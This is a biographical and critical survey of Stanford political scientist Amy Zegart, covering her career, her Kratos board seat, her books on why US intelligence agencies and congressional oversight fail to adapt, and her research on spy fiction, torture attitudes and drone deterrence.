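# Amy Zegart: career, books on intelligence reform, and turn to technology and AI

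## Education, early jobs and university posts

Amy Zegart (born 1967) is an American political scientist at Stanford University who studies US intelligence agencies and, increasingly, how new technology affects national security. Her 2007 book *Spying Blind* examines why the CIA and the FBI failed to stop the attacks of 11 September 2001. The FBI adopted it for training new agents, according to Stanford University's October 2025 profile of her, *Studying the secret world of spycraft*. *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms* (2022), on espionage in the digital age, was a bestseller. She has testified before the House and Senate intelligence committees, and she writes for newspapers and the magazine *Foreign Affairs*.

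The "Intelligence Community" in Zegart's titles and testimony is the group of eighteen US government agencies, including the CIA and parts of the FBI, that collect and analyse information for national security. In *A View from the CT Foxhole*, a Combating Terrorism Center interview from just before her 2022 book came out, she proposed a new agency and counted it as the nineteenth. About half of the existing agencies belong to the Defense Department. The National Security Council (NSC) is a White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president. Formally it is a committee of the president and senior cabinet members, but the name often means its staff, who collect the departments' views, prepare choices for the president and follow up on decisions. Congress created the NSC and the CIA in the National Security Act of 1947. It oversees them through committees, which question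 officials at hearings, set budgets and write the laws that bind the agencies. The main committees for intelligence are one select committee in the Senate and one in the House, and they do much of their work in private.

### China, Harvard and the Stanford doctorate

Zegart's first subject was China. She was 11 and living in Kentucky when the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping toured the United States in 1979, and television pictures of him in a cowboy hat at a Texas rodeo fascinated her. A Taiwanese graduate student who lived nearby taught her Mandarin after school. She attended Phillips Academy, a boarding school in Andover, Massachusetts, partly because few other American high schools taught the language. While a student there, she spent a summer in Beijing. She graduated from Harvard in 1989 with a degree in East Asian studies.

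In June of that year the Chinese government violently put down the democracy protests in Tiananmen Square, killing hundreds, perhaps thousands, of people. Zegart won a Fulbright scholarship, a US government grant for study abroad, to research the protest movement. She interviewed dissidents and had to learn how to protect them as sources, which was useful practice for her later interviews with CIA and FBI employees, conducted on condition of anonymity.

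Accounts differ on where she spent the Fulbright year. According to Stanford University, she travelled to China and did research in Beijing within months of the killings. According to another account, she moved to Hong Kong, then still a British colony, and studied there for the year. Both may be right if she lived in Hong Kong and travelled to the mainland for interviews. Her official biographies list the scholarship but not the place.

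By 1991 Zegart was a graduate student at Stanford, where she took a course that the political scientists Terry Karl and Condoleezza Rice taught together. Rice had recently served on George H. W. Bush's NSC staff and would later become national security adviser and secretary of state under George W. Bush. Karl and Rice held very different political views, and Zegart says their disagreements in class pushed her to think in new ways. "I got hooked," she told the university's interviewer. Rice became her mentor and supervised her doctorate. Stanford University's *Amy Zegart*, her page at the political science department, lists 1993 for her master's and 1996 for her PhD. Her dissertation, on how the United States built its national security agencies, won the American Political Science Association's Leonard D. White prize and became her first book.

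### McKinsey, the White House and the 2000 campaign

Nearly every biography of Zegart mentions two early jobs outside academia, at the consulting firm McKinsey & Company and on the NSC staff, but few details of either are on record.

She spent three years at McKinsey advising large companies on strategy and "organizational effectiveness", according to Knight-Hennessy Scholars' *Amy Zegart*, a biography published by Stanford's graduate scholarship programme. In consulting, that term refers to how well a company's structure and procedures suit its aims. CISAC's *Amy Zegart*, a more recent biography from one of her Stanford research centres, gives the length only as "several years". Both biographies place the job before her academic career, but neither gives dates.

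According to one account, Zegart worked at McKinsey between the Fulbright and graduate school, but the other dates make this unlikely. She left Harvard in 1989, spent a year on the scholarship, and was in Rice's class in 1991, which leaves room for perhaps one year of consulting, not three. The three years between finishing her doctorate in 1996 and joining the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 1999 look more probable, though this is an inference, and she could have worked at the firm twice. The order matters a little in judging whether her ideas came from consulting. Her books examine a question that consultants also ask, whether an organisation's design fits its job, but if the later dates are right, she had already written a dissertation on it before she joined McKinsey.

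Zeringue (2007), in *What is Amy Zegart reading*, a short entry on a books blog, places Zegart on the Clinton administration's NSC staff in 1993, Clinton's first year in office and the year of her master's degree. Her official biographies confirm the post but don't describe her duties or how long she stayed. A single year in the middle of a doctorate suggests that the job was short and fairly junior. It put her inside one of the three organisations that her dissertation examined, the others being the CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the committee of the country's most senior military officers.

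Seven years later she worked for the other party, as a foreign policy adviser to the Bush-Cheney presidential campaign of 2000, whose foreign policy team Rice led. Again, the biographies give only her job title, so they don't show which of the campaign's positions, if any, Zegart shaped. Zegart did not follow Rice into the new administration but kept the post she already had at UCLA.

### UCLA and the return to Stanford

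Zegart taught public policy at UCLA, in what is now the Luskin School of Public Affairs, from 1999 to 2011. A reference entry from the early 2000s, *Zegart, Amy B. 1967–*, lists her as an assistant professor. She did not yet have tenure when she researched *Spying Blind*, and she has said she knew that investigating the FBI and the CIA could end her career. She left UCLA as a full professor, and the *National Journal*, a Washington politics magazine, named her one of the ten most influential experts in intelligence reform.

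From 2009 to 2011 Zegart sat on a panel on improving intelligence analysis at the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. She has also served on advisory boards for the Los Angeles Police Department's counter-terrorism work and for the association of FBI intelligence analysts, and on an Energy Department task force on nuclear non-proliferation.

In 2011 she moved back to Stanford as a senior fellow of the Hoover Institution, still her main post. Hoover is a public policy research centre that Herbert Hoover, later the US president, founded in 1919 as a library on war. It is part of the university but has its own director (since 2020, Rice) and its own donors, and its fellows generally lean conservative. Zegart is also a professor of political science "by courtesy", a secondary appointment for someone whose main job is elsewhere in the university. According to CISAC,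 she teaches 100 students a year in a course on how new technologies are changing espionage.

Zegart has been both a researcher and an administrator at Hoover, where she served as chief academic officer. Her official biographies give no dates for that post, but Coursalytics' *Amy Beth Zegart*, a course directory's copy of an older Stanford profile, lists her as associate director for academic affairs from 2013 to 2015. This is probably the same job under another name. She now leads Hoover's Technology Policy Accelerator, its programme on emerging technology and public policy.

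She also directs the Robert and Marion Oster National Security Affairs Fellows Program, which brings senior people from the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and the State Department to live and work at Stanford. The fellowship has nearly 200 alumni. In 2013 she added a mentorship scheme that pairs fellows with undergraduates, and it now runs as a course through all three terms of the academic year. Zegart deliberately admits students who know nothing about national security, and the autumn 2025 group came from 12 majors and included many engineers. She connects this work with having often been an outsider herself, as a Southerner at a New England boarding school and then as an American asking questions in Beijing. She tells students that they don't have to join the government to serve the country, and she hopes they will keep national security in mind "wherever they end up working".

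Zegart is a senior fellow at the Freeman Spogli Institute (FSI), Stanford's institute for international studies. FSI houses the Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), where political scientists work with natural scientists and engineers on problems such as nuclear weapons and cyber attacks. She co-directed CISAC from 2013 to 2018 and in the same years founded and co-directed a university programme on cyber policy. If the dates in the older profile are right, she helped run CISAC, the cyber programme, the officers' fellowship and Hoover's academic affairs at the same time for about two years.

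Her newest affiliation is with the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI), which opened in 2019 to bring computer scientists together with researchers in law, medicine, the social sciences and the humanities. She became chair of its steering committee on AI and international security in 2021. A news item listed on Stanford HAI's *Amy Zegart* shows that she was also an associate director by November 2023. She still holds that post and is also a senior fellow. HAI runs a "boot camp" on AI for congressional staff, and Zegart has helped to organise such courses for more than a decade, first on cyber security and later on AI. In 2023 she also co-founded the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, a yearly report for policymakers.

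### Outside boards

Zegart sits on three boards outside the university, including that of the Council on Foreign Relations, a membership organisation and think tank in New York. The Council publishes *Foreign Affairs*, where several of her best-known essays appeared. Since January 2019 she has also been a director of mutual funds run by the Capital Group, the investment company behind American Funds.

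She took the third seat in September 2014, on the board of Kratos Defense & Security Solutions, which makes drones, satellite communications and missile defence systems, mainly for US national security agencies. Kratos (2014) cited her knowledge of the spread of military drones when it announced the appointment, and its chief executive, Eric DeMarco, said her experience would help the company in drones and cyber warfare.

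Zegart chairs the Kratos committee that proposes new directors, and she holds a Top Secret security clearance, according to the company's annual filing to shareholders, its *Proxy Statement* (2026). Kratos paid her $400,300 for 2025, with $65,000 in cash and the rest in 10,000 stock units, each a promise of one share. At the end of that year she held 100,000 units, of which 90,000 had vested. At $33.53 each, the value Kratos put on the units it granted in May 2025, they would be worth about $3.35 million, though their value changes with the share price.

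That price depends heavily on what the Pentagon buys. Kratos lists cuts or delays in military spending among the main risks to its business. GE Aerospace (2026) announced in February that it and Kratos had jointly won a $12.4 million Air Force contract to design an engine for small combat drones. When Zegart argues that the United States should adopt new military technology faster, or spend more on it, she is recommending something she could profit from. Her research has at times overlapped closely with the company's business. George Mason University's *Amy Zegart*, a biography from around 2017, lists a study of drones and coercion among her research in progress. She had been on the Kratos board for about three years by then.

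Her Stanford biographies disclose the Kratos seat, but a reader has to go to the company's filing for the sums. Kratos classes her as an "independent" director, which under the stock exchange's rules refers to her distance from the company's management, not to whether she cares how much the company sells. It is harder to judge whether the seat has influenced her views. Her central complaint, that American security agencies are badly designed and slow to change, cannot have come from the board seat, because she published the first version in 1999, fifteen years before she joined. Her later arguments about technology overlap with her time at Kratos, so readers have more reason to keep the seat in mind when judging them.

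## Why intelligence agencies are badly designed and slow to change

When Zegart was a graduate student, American political scientists explained the design of government agencies mainly by studying domestic regulators, such as those that police pollution or trade. In the usual account, interest groups press legislators for an agency that suits them, and the legislators, who want to be re-elected, write its structure into law. Zegart doubted that anyone had built the CIA this way. Her dissertation became *Flawed by Design* (1999), and its argument runs roughly as follows:

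1. Few interest groups lobby about spy agencies or military staffs, partly because so much of the work is secret.
2. Legislators therefore win few votes by working on such agencies, and they leave most of the design to the executive branch.
3. Presidents want agencies that work, since voters hold them responsible for foreign policy, but they have little time or political capital to spend on organisation charts.
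4. Existing departments have a lot to lose from a new rival, because diplomacy, war and intelligence overlap.
5. So a new security agency takes its form from a bargain between the president and the departments, and some of the people who strike that bargain want the agency to be weak.
6. Later reformers face the same opponents, so the early faults tend to last.

Zegart lays much of the blame on things Americans like about their government: frequent elections, the separation of powers, majority rule and compromise.

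### The CIA in 1947

The CIA is the clearest example. During the Second World War, the United States had a central spy service, the Office of Strategic Services. Its head, William Donovan, wanted a permanent successor that would report directly to the president. The Army, the Navy, the State Department and the FBI, which all did their own intelligence work, opposed the plan. President Truman closed the service in 1945, and the small coordinating group he set up a few months later had to borrow its staff and money from the departments.

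When Congress took up the National Security Act in 1947, Truman's main aim was to bring the Army and the Navy under a single defence secretary, and the Navy was resisting. White House aides kept the passage on the CIA short and vague so that a quarrel over intelligence would not endanger the merger. The Act required the CIA to coordinate the government's intelligence but let every department keep its own. According to Stanford University Press's summary of *Flawed by Design*, this left the agency without the legal authority to do its job. Half a century later, Zegart notes in *Spying Blind* (2007), the director of central intelligence, who ran the CIA and was supposed to lead the whole Intelligence Community, still controlled less than 20 per cent of the intelligence budget, while the secretary of defense controlled the rest.

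The other two bodies in the book were also badly designed at first. Navy opposition produced a weak Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose members had little reason to overrule one another. This design lasted almost forty years, until Congress strengthened the chairman in 1986. The NSC was a by-product of the same compromise, but several presidents used loopholes in the Act to turn its staff into a powerful office of their own. They did not need a new law to do this, which is probably why the NSC recovered and the Joint Chiefs did not.

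Premise 2 is the most questionable. Political scientists such as Mathew McCubbins and Barry Weingast argue that Congress can control an agency while appearing to ignore it, because officials who fear for their budgets avoid displeasing legislators. If so, inactive committees are poor evidence that legislators have little influence. Zegart later gave Congress a larger role in her account. The Wilson Quarterly's *Intelligence Tests* quotes her 2007 complaint that Pentagon officials and their "turf-conscious congressional supporters" had been "torpedoing intelligence reform forever".

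Three cases from one statute are also a narrow base for a general theory, and the next big reorganisation only partly fits it. In 2004 relatives of people who died on 11 September lobbied hard for a new director of national intelligence, senators took up the cause, and President Bush somewhat reluctantly agreed. That is close to what the theory of domestic agencies would predict. But the Pentagon's allies in the House made sure the law protected the defense secretary's authority, much as the departments had protected their own in 1947.

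In 1947, Congress denied the CIA police powers and any role in internal security because people feared a secret police. A weak, divided spy service is a defect if the only goal is to find foreign threats, but some people then also wanted to prevent a secret police.

### Adaptation failure

In 1999 Zegart planned to compare how well different foreign policy agencies had adjusted to the end of the Cold War, but the officials and experts she asked all told her that none had done particularly well, so there was little to compare. After the attacks of 2001, she could assess how well the agencies had adapted to a specific threat, terrorism. She argued that U.S. intelligence agencies had failed to adapt, first in a 2005 article in *International Security*, *September 11 and the Adaptation Failure of U.S. Intelligence Agencies*, and then in *Spying Blind*.

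When Zegart asked the FBI for unclassified documents, officials promised to send them and then mailed her photocopies of the bureau's website, according to Stanford University. When she finally got an interview with the director, she was told there was nothing worth studying. A government official telephoned to threaten her and urge her to stop, so she hired a First Amendment lawyer. She knew that in the 1950s the Pentagon had classified Roberta Wohlstetter's study of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor for five years, although all of Wohlstetter's sources were unclassified. In the end, 75 current and former officials talked to Zegart, all but five anonymously. She used their anecdotes without corroboration but required a second source or a document for assertions of fact.

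Zegart says an organisation has adapted only if it has made a large change, or many small ones that add up to a large one, and the result has improved its fit with the world around it. An agency can therefore reform constantly and still suffer adaptation failure if the threats it faces change faster. She needs this distinction because the CIA and the FBI did change. Direct spending on counterterrorism roughly quintupled in the 1990s, the CIA led a special unit on Osama bin Laden from 1996, and the FBI doubled the number of agents on terrorism cases.

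To make her case, Zegart has to show that officials saw the threat, knew that their agencies needed reform, and did not achieve it. The first is easy to show. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, wrote in a December 1998 memo that "we are at war" with bin Laden, and he told Congress in February 2001 that terrorism was the greatest threat to the country.

Zegart collected twelve unclassified studies of intelligence and counterterrorism from 1991 to 2001, by commissions, government bodies and think tanks. They contained 340 recommendations about intelligence, most of which concerned personnel and information sharing, coordination between agencies, the setting of priorities, or the use of human spies. She asked at least two informed people what had happened to each recommendation and, where they disagreed, recorded the more generous answer. Before the September 11 attacks, the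 government carried out 35 in full, 30 in part and 7 to an unknown extent. It took no action on the other 268, or 79 per cent. *The State of Intelligence Reform, 2009* (2010), an article in the CIA's journal, describes a similar pattern in the intelligence community's first 60 years, when most of 14 studies led to little substantial change.

This count is the most original evidence in the book, but it's less decisive than it looks. It gives equal weight to a proposal to restructure an agency and a proposal to study a problem further. Only a third of the recommendations came from studies of counterterrorism or law enforcement, and almost half of those came from one document, the FBI's own strategic plan. No government could have adopted every recommendation, because nine of the studies recommended more human spying and one recommended less.

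More seriously, an ignored recommendation is evidence of failure only if following it would have helped. Zegart's best answer is that the two main official inquiries into the attacks found the same weaknesses as the earlier studies. This agreement is not wholly independent, though, because Zegart built her collection from a list of past reform studies that the congressional inquiry had drawn up.

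Zegart gives three reasons why agencies fail to adapt, each corresponding to a way of reforming them. One way is for an agency to reform itself, but the nature of organisations makes this difficult. Leaders have limited time and information, specialised units cannot see one another's work, and routines become harder to change with age. Companies have the same problems, but they can go out of business. Of the 5.5 million American firms that the Census Bureau tracked in 1990, 31 per cent no longer existed four years later. By contrast, the political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that 85 per cent of a sample of federal agencies from 1923 still existed fifty years later.

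The second way is for the president to order reform, which fails because politicians and officials act in their own interest. No president wins an election by changing the CIA's personnel system, and departments that would lose power resist. The third way is for Congress to pass a law. The most far-reaching changes usually need one, but the American system of government is fragmented, and its two chambers and many committees give opponents repeated chances to stop or weaken a bill.

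### The 23 missed opportunities

These obstacles to reform left old weaknesses in place. Zegart groups them into structure, culture and career incentives, and she blames them for 23 missed chances to disrupt the September 11 plot, 11 at the CIA and 12 at the FBI.

In January 2000 the CIA watched a meeting of al-Qaeda members in Malaysia. It learned the full name of one of them, Khalid al-Mihdhar, and that he had a visa for the United States. Officers then lost him in Bangkok. The CIA had separate field offices for Malaysia and Thailand, and nobody was responsible for following a suspect from one country to the other. The CIA did not put al-Mihdhar on the State Department's watch list until 23 August 2001, because keeping terrorists out of the country had never been a routine part of its officers' work. They also had little reason to tell the FBI about him. One official told Zegart that being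 too strict with secrets never ruined anyone's career. Meanwhile, al-Mihdhar and another future hijacker, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had lived in San Diego under their own names. Al-Hazmi was listed in the telephone directory, and both men knew an FBI informant.

Three FBI field offices found clues to the plot in the summer of 2001. An agent in Phoenix warned headquarters that bin Laden might be sending people to American flight schools. Agents in Minneapolis arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student with suspicious habits, who later pleaded guilty to conspiracy in the plot. New York began looking for al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi. The bureau's 56 field offices worked largely on their own, and the agents on these three cases did not know about one another. New York gave its search to an agent who had just finished his first year, because FBI agents got ahead by winning convictions, not by looking for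 people who might commit a crime later. On the night of the attacks, the bureau's information centre found al-Mihdhar's correct San Diego address in a few hours.

Zegart also cites the record to dispute claims that individual leaders were to blame. Former Clinton officials said that daily White House meetings had prevented attacks at the turn of the millennium, and that Bush's team should have held such meetings in 2001. But the crucial arrest in 1999 came about because a customs inspector noticed a fidgety driver, who was bringing explosives from Canada to bomb Los Angeles airport. The inspector did not recall any warning to look out for terrorists.

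Some of the 23 chances overlap. Seven of the CIA's eleven involve failures to pass on or act on much the same information about al-Mihdhar, al-Hazmi and a third man at the Malaysia meeting, and Moussaoui's arrest is on both agencies' lists. Zegart also emphasizes that the CIA missed every chance, which she calls "100 percent failure", but she drew up the list after the plot had succeeded. If someone had taken one of these chances and stopped the attacks, there would be no list, so a perfect record of failure was almost inevitable. The count also excludes the plots that the agencies disrupted in the 1990s.

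### Hindsight, Betts and Pillar

A related complaint is that clues look obvious only afterwards. Wohlstetter had made this point about Pearl Harbor, where the warnings were present but buried in irrelevant information. Zegart replies that the CIA had already identified the Malaysia meeting as important and was reporting on it to the national security adviser. "The signal was not missed. It was found and then lost." Her reply is convincing for al-Mihdhar but less so for the Phoenix memo, which contained no direct warning of the plot and reached a bureau that was also hearing about threats to shopping malls and power plants.

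Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, doubts that anyone can prevent such failures. "The best of intelligence systems will have big failures," he writes in *Enemies of Intelligence* (2007). Zegart cites an earlier version of that line and accepts it, but she says American agencies were nowhere close to the best. She responds less convincingly to Betts's argument that reformers should move in small steps because improving one part of an intelligence system damages others. For instance, sharing secrets more widely gives a traitor more to steal. Zegart also found no agency that had adapted well, so she has no benchmark for how much better the CIA and the FBI could have done.

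Two other critics, Joshua Rovner and Austin Long, disputed the 2005 article and wrote of an "apparent failure". *International Security* published their letter with Zegart's reply as *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?* (2006).

Paul Pillar, a former deputy chief of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, objected that Zegart took tactical failures as proof that the whole system was broken. An essay in Responsible Statecraft (2021) similarly argues that the intelligence agencies succeeded strategically, because by early 2001 they had publicly named bin Laden's group as the top threat to the country, even though they did not uncover the 9/11 plot. It adds that the CIA brought officers from rival directorates together for counterterrorism work without outside pressure, which counts against the view that agencies cannot reform themselves.

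If the strategic warning was good, some of the blame moves to the presidents who received it. Betts, too, worries more about leaders who ignore intelligence than about leaders who distort it, according to a 2007 review of his book in The American Interest. Zegart's own evidence supports this view, since she documents at length that Clinton, Bush and their advisers knew about the danger. Her account of why they did not reform the agencies doesn't explain why they did not do more against al-Qaeda's bases in Afghanistan. But good strategic warning doesn't excuse the CIA's tactical failures, because knowing who will attack is of little use if the officers who find the attackers then lose them.

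In a 2022 review, Dahl calls *Spying Blind* the most comprehensive academic study of the intelligence failures before the September 11 attacks. He notes that not all experts accept organisation as the main explanation. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, put more weight on a "failure of imagination" across government and society.

In 2007 Zegart reported that reform had largely stalled even after the 2001 attacks, and she took this as support for her three causes. Pillar drew a different lesson in *Unintelligent Design*, published in The National Interest. He argued that the 9/11 Commission got its new director of national intelligence, but that the office was an ill-conceived bureaucracy. Twenty years after the attacks, Zegart was more generous than she had been in the book. In *American Spies Are Fighting the Last War, Again*, an essay on the Hoover Institution's website, she credited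 the rebuilt agencies with "stunning counterterrorism successes", including the operation against bin Laden. Her three causes had not gone away, so they seem to slow adaptation but not prevent it.

Some of the people she criticised read her work. The FBI used *Spying Blind* in training, the CIA's journal reviewed *Flawed by Design* in 2001, and the Senate Intelligence Committee pressed her for remedies at its reform hearings in 2004. It is harder to connect any particular reform to her work.

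### Why Congress supervises spies badly

By the time *Spying Blind* came out, public debate had moved on to the CIA's secret prisons and the National Security Agency's warrantless wiretapping. Congress had become more sceptical of the spy agencies than at any time since the 1970s, according to The Hill's review of the book, *Blaming the bureaucrats first*. Zegart then asked whether Congress could do much with its scepticism. In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), she called Congress the least reformed part of the intelligence system.

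Zegart again starts from elections. Members of Congress want to keep their seats, and work on intelligence wins hardly any votes. Voters pay little attention to it, members can't talk about what they do, and no district depends on spying the way Iowa depends on farming. So members avoid the intelligence committees or leave them early, and few learn enough to ask good questions. *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, her essay from the same year, reports that two of the 535 members of Congress in 2009 and 2010 had ever worked in an intelligence agency. The House limited service on its intelligence committee to four terms, and the Senate had an eight-year limit until 2005. Almost no other committees had such rules. The table gives the share of members who served on a committee for ten years or more between 1975 and 2008.

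| Committee | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 31% | 23% |
| Armed Services | 30% | 32% |
| Intelligence | 15% | 5% |

The low House figure follows almost directly from the four-term rule. Zegart thinks members like term limits because they let them move quickly to more rewarding committees. Defenders of the rule say it stops the agencies from winning over the members who oversee them. Zegart answers that Congress has never applied this reasoning to the armed services committees, which face the same danger.

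Her measures of activity are weaker. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings and the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. From 1985 to 2005 the Senate Intelligence Committee considered an average of six bills a year, while the Commerce Committee considered 241. But Commerce covers a large part of the economy and the intelligence committee only a handful of agencies, so one would expect fewer intelligence bills. Zegart concedes that counting hearings and bills misses informal contacts, and that officials sometimes drop a plan because they fear a hearing. Oversight of that kind, she writes, "looks like no oversight at all", which is close to the objection that McCubbins and Weingast's work raises against her first book. Her more than eighty interviews strengthen her case, since nearly everyone she spoke to, in the agencies and in Congress, thought oversight was bad and getting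 worse.

Anderson (2011) praised *Eyes on Spies* for its account of congressional incentives but noted that it has almost nothing on the law of oversight. Zegart goes too far in concluding that Congress has made meaningful oversight "next to impossible" for itself. In 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee published the summary of a study of the CIA's treatment of prisoners, after its staff had spent years reviewing millions of pages of agency records.

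The other half of the argument is that the intelligence committees don't control the money. They approve programmes, but separate appropriations committees fund them, so an agency that loses in one committee can try the other. The Senate appropriations subcommittee that handled intelligence also handled the whole defence budget, about $636 billion for 2010, with seven professional staff. Senator Kit Bond said it usually got through the intelligence bill in "about twenty minutes". Secrecy makes it harder for the intelligence committees to object in public. In 2004 Senator John D. Rockefeller IV revealed that the Senate Intelligence Committee had voted twice to end a secret satellite programme, but the appropriators had kept it alive. *The New York Times* reported that the programme's cost had grown from $5 billion to $9.5 billion and that the satellites could take pictures only by day and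 in clear weather.

Zegart recommended that the House abolish its term limits, that both chambers give their intelligence committees control of intelligence funding, and that the committees get stronger staffs. She did not expect any of this to happen soon. The Senate had already rejected the funding change by 73 to 24 after the 2001 attacks. Only one member of the Appropriations Committee, Mike DeWine, voted in favour, and he also sat on the Intelligence Committee.

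## From spy agencies to digital technology

*Eyes on Spies* came out in 2011, the year Zegart moved to Stanford. Until then she had written mostly about how the US government organises its security agencies, and a 2014 biographical note still listed that as her field. By 2018 her note listed "technology and international security" first. Her articles in Defense One's archive include pieces on cyber strategy, the distance between Silicon Valley and Washington, and amateurs who track foreign nuclear programmes.

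Zegart describes her turn to technology as a return to an old problem with a new cause. She told the Combating Terrorism Center that new technology had brought the agencies to an "adapt-or-fail moment" like the one on 11 September 2001. That explains why the subject suited her, but not why she took it up when she did. Her new surroundings probably helped. CISAC put her among scientists and engineers, and she argues, according to Stanford University, that few institutions can match its mix of engineering, policy research and closeness to Silicon Valley. The amount of public evidence on technology may also have attracted her, since her work on the CIA and the FBI had depended on anonymous interviews.

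Her first large projects in the new field were about cyber security. She worked for the Stanford Cyber Policy Program and, from 2014, also helped to organise short courses that taught congressional staff about cyber attacks. Stanford HAI held its first AI course for congressional staff in August 2022. The courses address the lack of expertise in Congress that she described in *Eyes on Spies*, but not the electoral reasons for it.

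*Bytes, Bombs, and Spies* (2019), which she edited with the Stanford cyber policy researcher Herbert Lin, is about cyber attacks that the United States might carry out. The contributors discuss when such attacks would deter an enemy, when they might start a larger war, and how commanders should plan them. Austin Long, one of the two critics of her 2005 article, wrote a chapter. In another, Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay describe a danger of hacking an enemy's nuclear command system. A country can show off its missiles to frighten an enemy, but if it reveals the hack, the enemy will repair the flaw. So it keeps the hack secret, and in a crisis both sides may think they have the advantage.

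Zegart also began to write for businesses. She and Rice taught a course at Stanford's business school for many years, and their book *Political Risk* (2018) argues that companies now face political trouble from activists and hackers as well as from governments. One of its cases is SeaWorld, whose share price fell by more than half after a low-budget documentary about its captive killer whales. By October 2026 the two had nearly finished a second book, which Zegart described in an interview in *How Frontier Technology Is Rewriting the Rules of Power* (Morgan, 2026). Its first part argues that the international order after 1945 rested on shared trade rules, American economic policies that helped other countries grow, and American military protection. Zegart says all of these have "come undone" and will not return. The other two-thirds tells companies what they can learn from national security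 officials. That advice may well be useful even if the old order partly recovers, since companies would still need plans for disruption.

### Spy fiction and torture

When Zegart taught her intelligence course at UCLA in 2009, spy agencies were so unpopular that she expected protesters and empty seats. The room was full, according to Stanford News' *Inside the secret world of U.S. intelligence with Stanford scholar Amy Zegart*. She surveyed about 100 of the students and found that regular viewers of *24* were more likely than other students to approve of waterboarding, an interrogation method that simulates drowning. The show's hero, Jack Bauer, stops imminent attacks by torturing suspects. Zegart calls such fiction "spytainment".

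A hundred students who had chosen a course on spying were unlikely to be representative of Americans in general, so she commissioned two national polls from YouGov, in August 2012 and October 2013. Each had about 1,000 respondents, and the second had a margin of error of 4.3 percentage points. The table combines figures from Zegart (2013), *Real Spies, Fake Spies, NSA, and More*, and *How Fake Spies Ruin Real Intelligence*, the Hoover Institution's extract from her 2022 book. The NSA is the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications.

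| Opinion | Year and type of fiction | Watch more | Watch less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to assassinate known terrorists | 2012, television | 84% | 70% |
| Right to send suspects to a country that tortures | 2012, television | 60% | 45% |
| Right to waterboard suspects | 2012, television | 38% | 28% |
| Favourable view of the NSA | 2013, films | 58% | 34% |
| Approve of NSA phone and internet collection | 2013, television | 44% | 29% |

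These are correlations, and Zegart acknowledges that people who already favour harsh methods may enjoy such shows more. In the 2013 poll she checked sex and party. Men who often watched spy television liked the NSA more than other men did, and the same held for Democrats. Age, military service and a general taste for toughness could still explain the link. In the book she argues that it could well be causal, because *L.A. Law* raised applications to law schools and *Top Gun* helped the Navy to recruit. Experiments by Erin Kearns and Joseph Young give her better support. People who saw torture work on screen became more favourable to it and more willing to sign a petition supporting it, though such experiments can't show how long the effect lasts.

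In 2012 Zegart went further and attributed a rise in support for torture to popular culture, according to Salon's *Torture grows in popularity* (2012). In a poll that year, 41 per cent of respondents supported torturing prisoners, more than in a 2007 poll that had asked the same question. The timing fits her explanation poorly, because her own figures show that the number of spy shows among the 100 most-watched programmes rose from two to twelve between the 1995 and 2005 seasons, before support for torture grew, and *24* had ended in 2010.

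Zegart's polls seem to conflict with two of her arguments about public trust. She blames spy fiction for the belief that all-powerful agencies are running out of control, yet its heaviest viewers trusted the NSA most. She also argues that the agencies need a better-informed public if they are to win its trust. But among people who could pick out the name of the director of national intelligence, 53 per cent viewed the NSA unfavourably, against 33 per cent of those who could not. She thinks many of the informed critics want proof that surveillance works, and that the NSA had explained why its programmes were legal without showing that they were useful. That explanation is plausible, but the poll did not test it.

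Her evidence that *24* influenced officials is more direct. Diane Beaver, a military lawyer at the Guantanamo Bay prison, ran meetings in 2002 to think up interrogation techniques and went on to approve waterboarding and the use of dogs. She later admitted that Jack Bauer "gave people lots of ideas". The dean of the West Point military academy was worried enough about his cadets to visit the makers of *24* and ask for episodes in which torture fails.

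### Drones, factories and credible threats

Theorists of deterrence such as Thomas Schelling held that a threat is most convincing when making it requires a sacrifice that a bluffer would not make. The usual example is the American force in Germany during the Cold War. Its purpose was more to ensure that a Soviet invasion would kill Americans, and so bring the United States into the war, than to win a ground war.

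In *Deterrence in the Drone Age*, Zegart (2014) argued that armed drones could reverse this logic. A costly move shows that a country is willing to start a fight but not that it will keep fighting, since voters tire of casualties. A Reaper drone cost about $12 million, a tenth the price of an F-22 fighter, and put no pilot at risk. A leader could therefore credibly threaten to send drones day after day.

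Between 2015 and 2017, she then tested the idea by surveying 259 experienced foreign officers taking courses at the National Defense University and the Naval War College. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, the results challenged the belief that costly signals are the most credible. Zegart gives three reasons why drones might persuade: a country can keep using them through a long war, they make fighting much cheaper for one side than for the other, and they make punishment of a particular person nearly certain. For the last reason, she draws on criminology studies that found that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the sentence.

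The study covers a narrow case: a state with advanced combat drones, which were then still in development, faces an opponent with none. Eighty per cent of the officers expected no more than 50 countries to have armed drones within ten years, so such encounters seemed likely, but Zegart also expects opponents to develop countermeasures. The officers were a convenience sample. They were students at American military colleges, so most probably came from friendly countries, whereas American drones would threaten enemies. Zegart concedes that a survey can't reproduce the stakes of a real conflict, though she reasonably prefers surveying officers to surveying undergraduates.

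The political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain draws the opposite conclusion from cheap warfare. She argues that American threats have lost credibility because they cost so little, so a weak state can't tell a serious threat from a casual one. She addresses a somewhat different question from Zegart, though, because she is concerned with whether the United States cares enough to act at all, while Zegart is concerned with how long it could continue once it had. A target that doubts the United States will act has little reason to worry about how long it could continue.

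Zegart joined the Kratos board shortly before the 2014 essay appeared, and the essay's author note does not mention her seat. The note to the published study does mention it. The study cites press coverage of Kratos's drones in its footnotes, but its disclosure statement reports no potential conflict of interest.

In October 2026 she extended the argument from weapons to the plants that make them. As Morgan summarises it, the "spear factory" may become a more credible sign of resolve than the tip of the spear. Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues (2026) write in *Out of Ammo*, a Council on Foreign Relations report, that the US-Israeli war with Iran severely depleted American stocks of interceptors and precision-guided weapons, which will take years to replace. They want the Pentagon to buy large numbers of cheap drones and sensors in the meantime. An enemy who sees working factories can't count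 on waiting for American stocks to run out.

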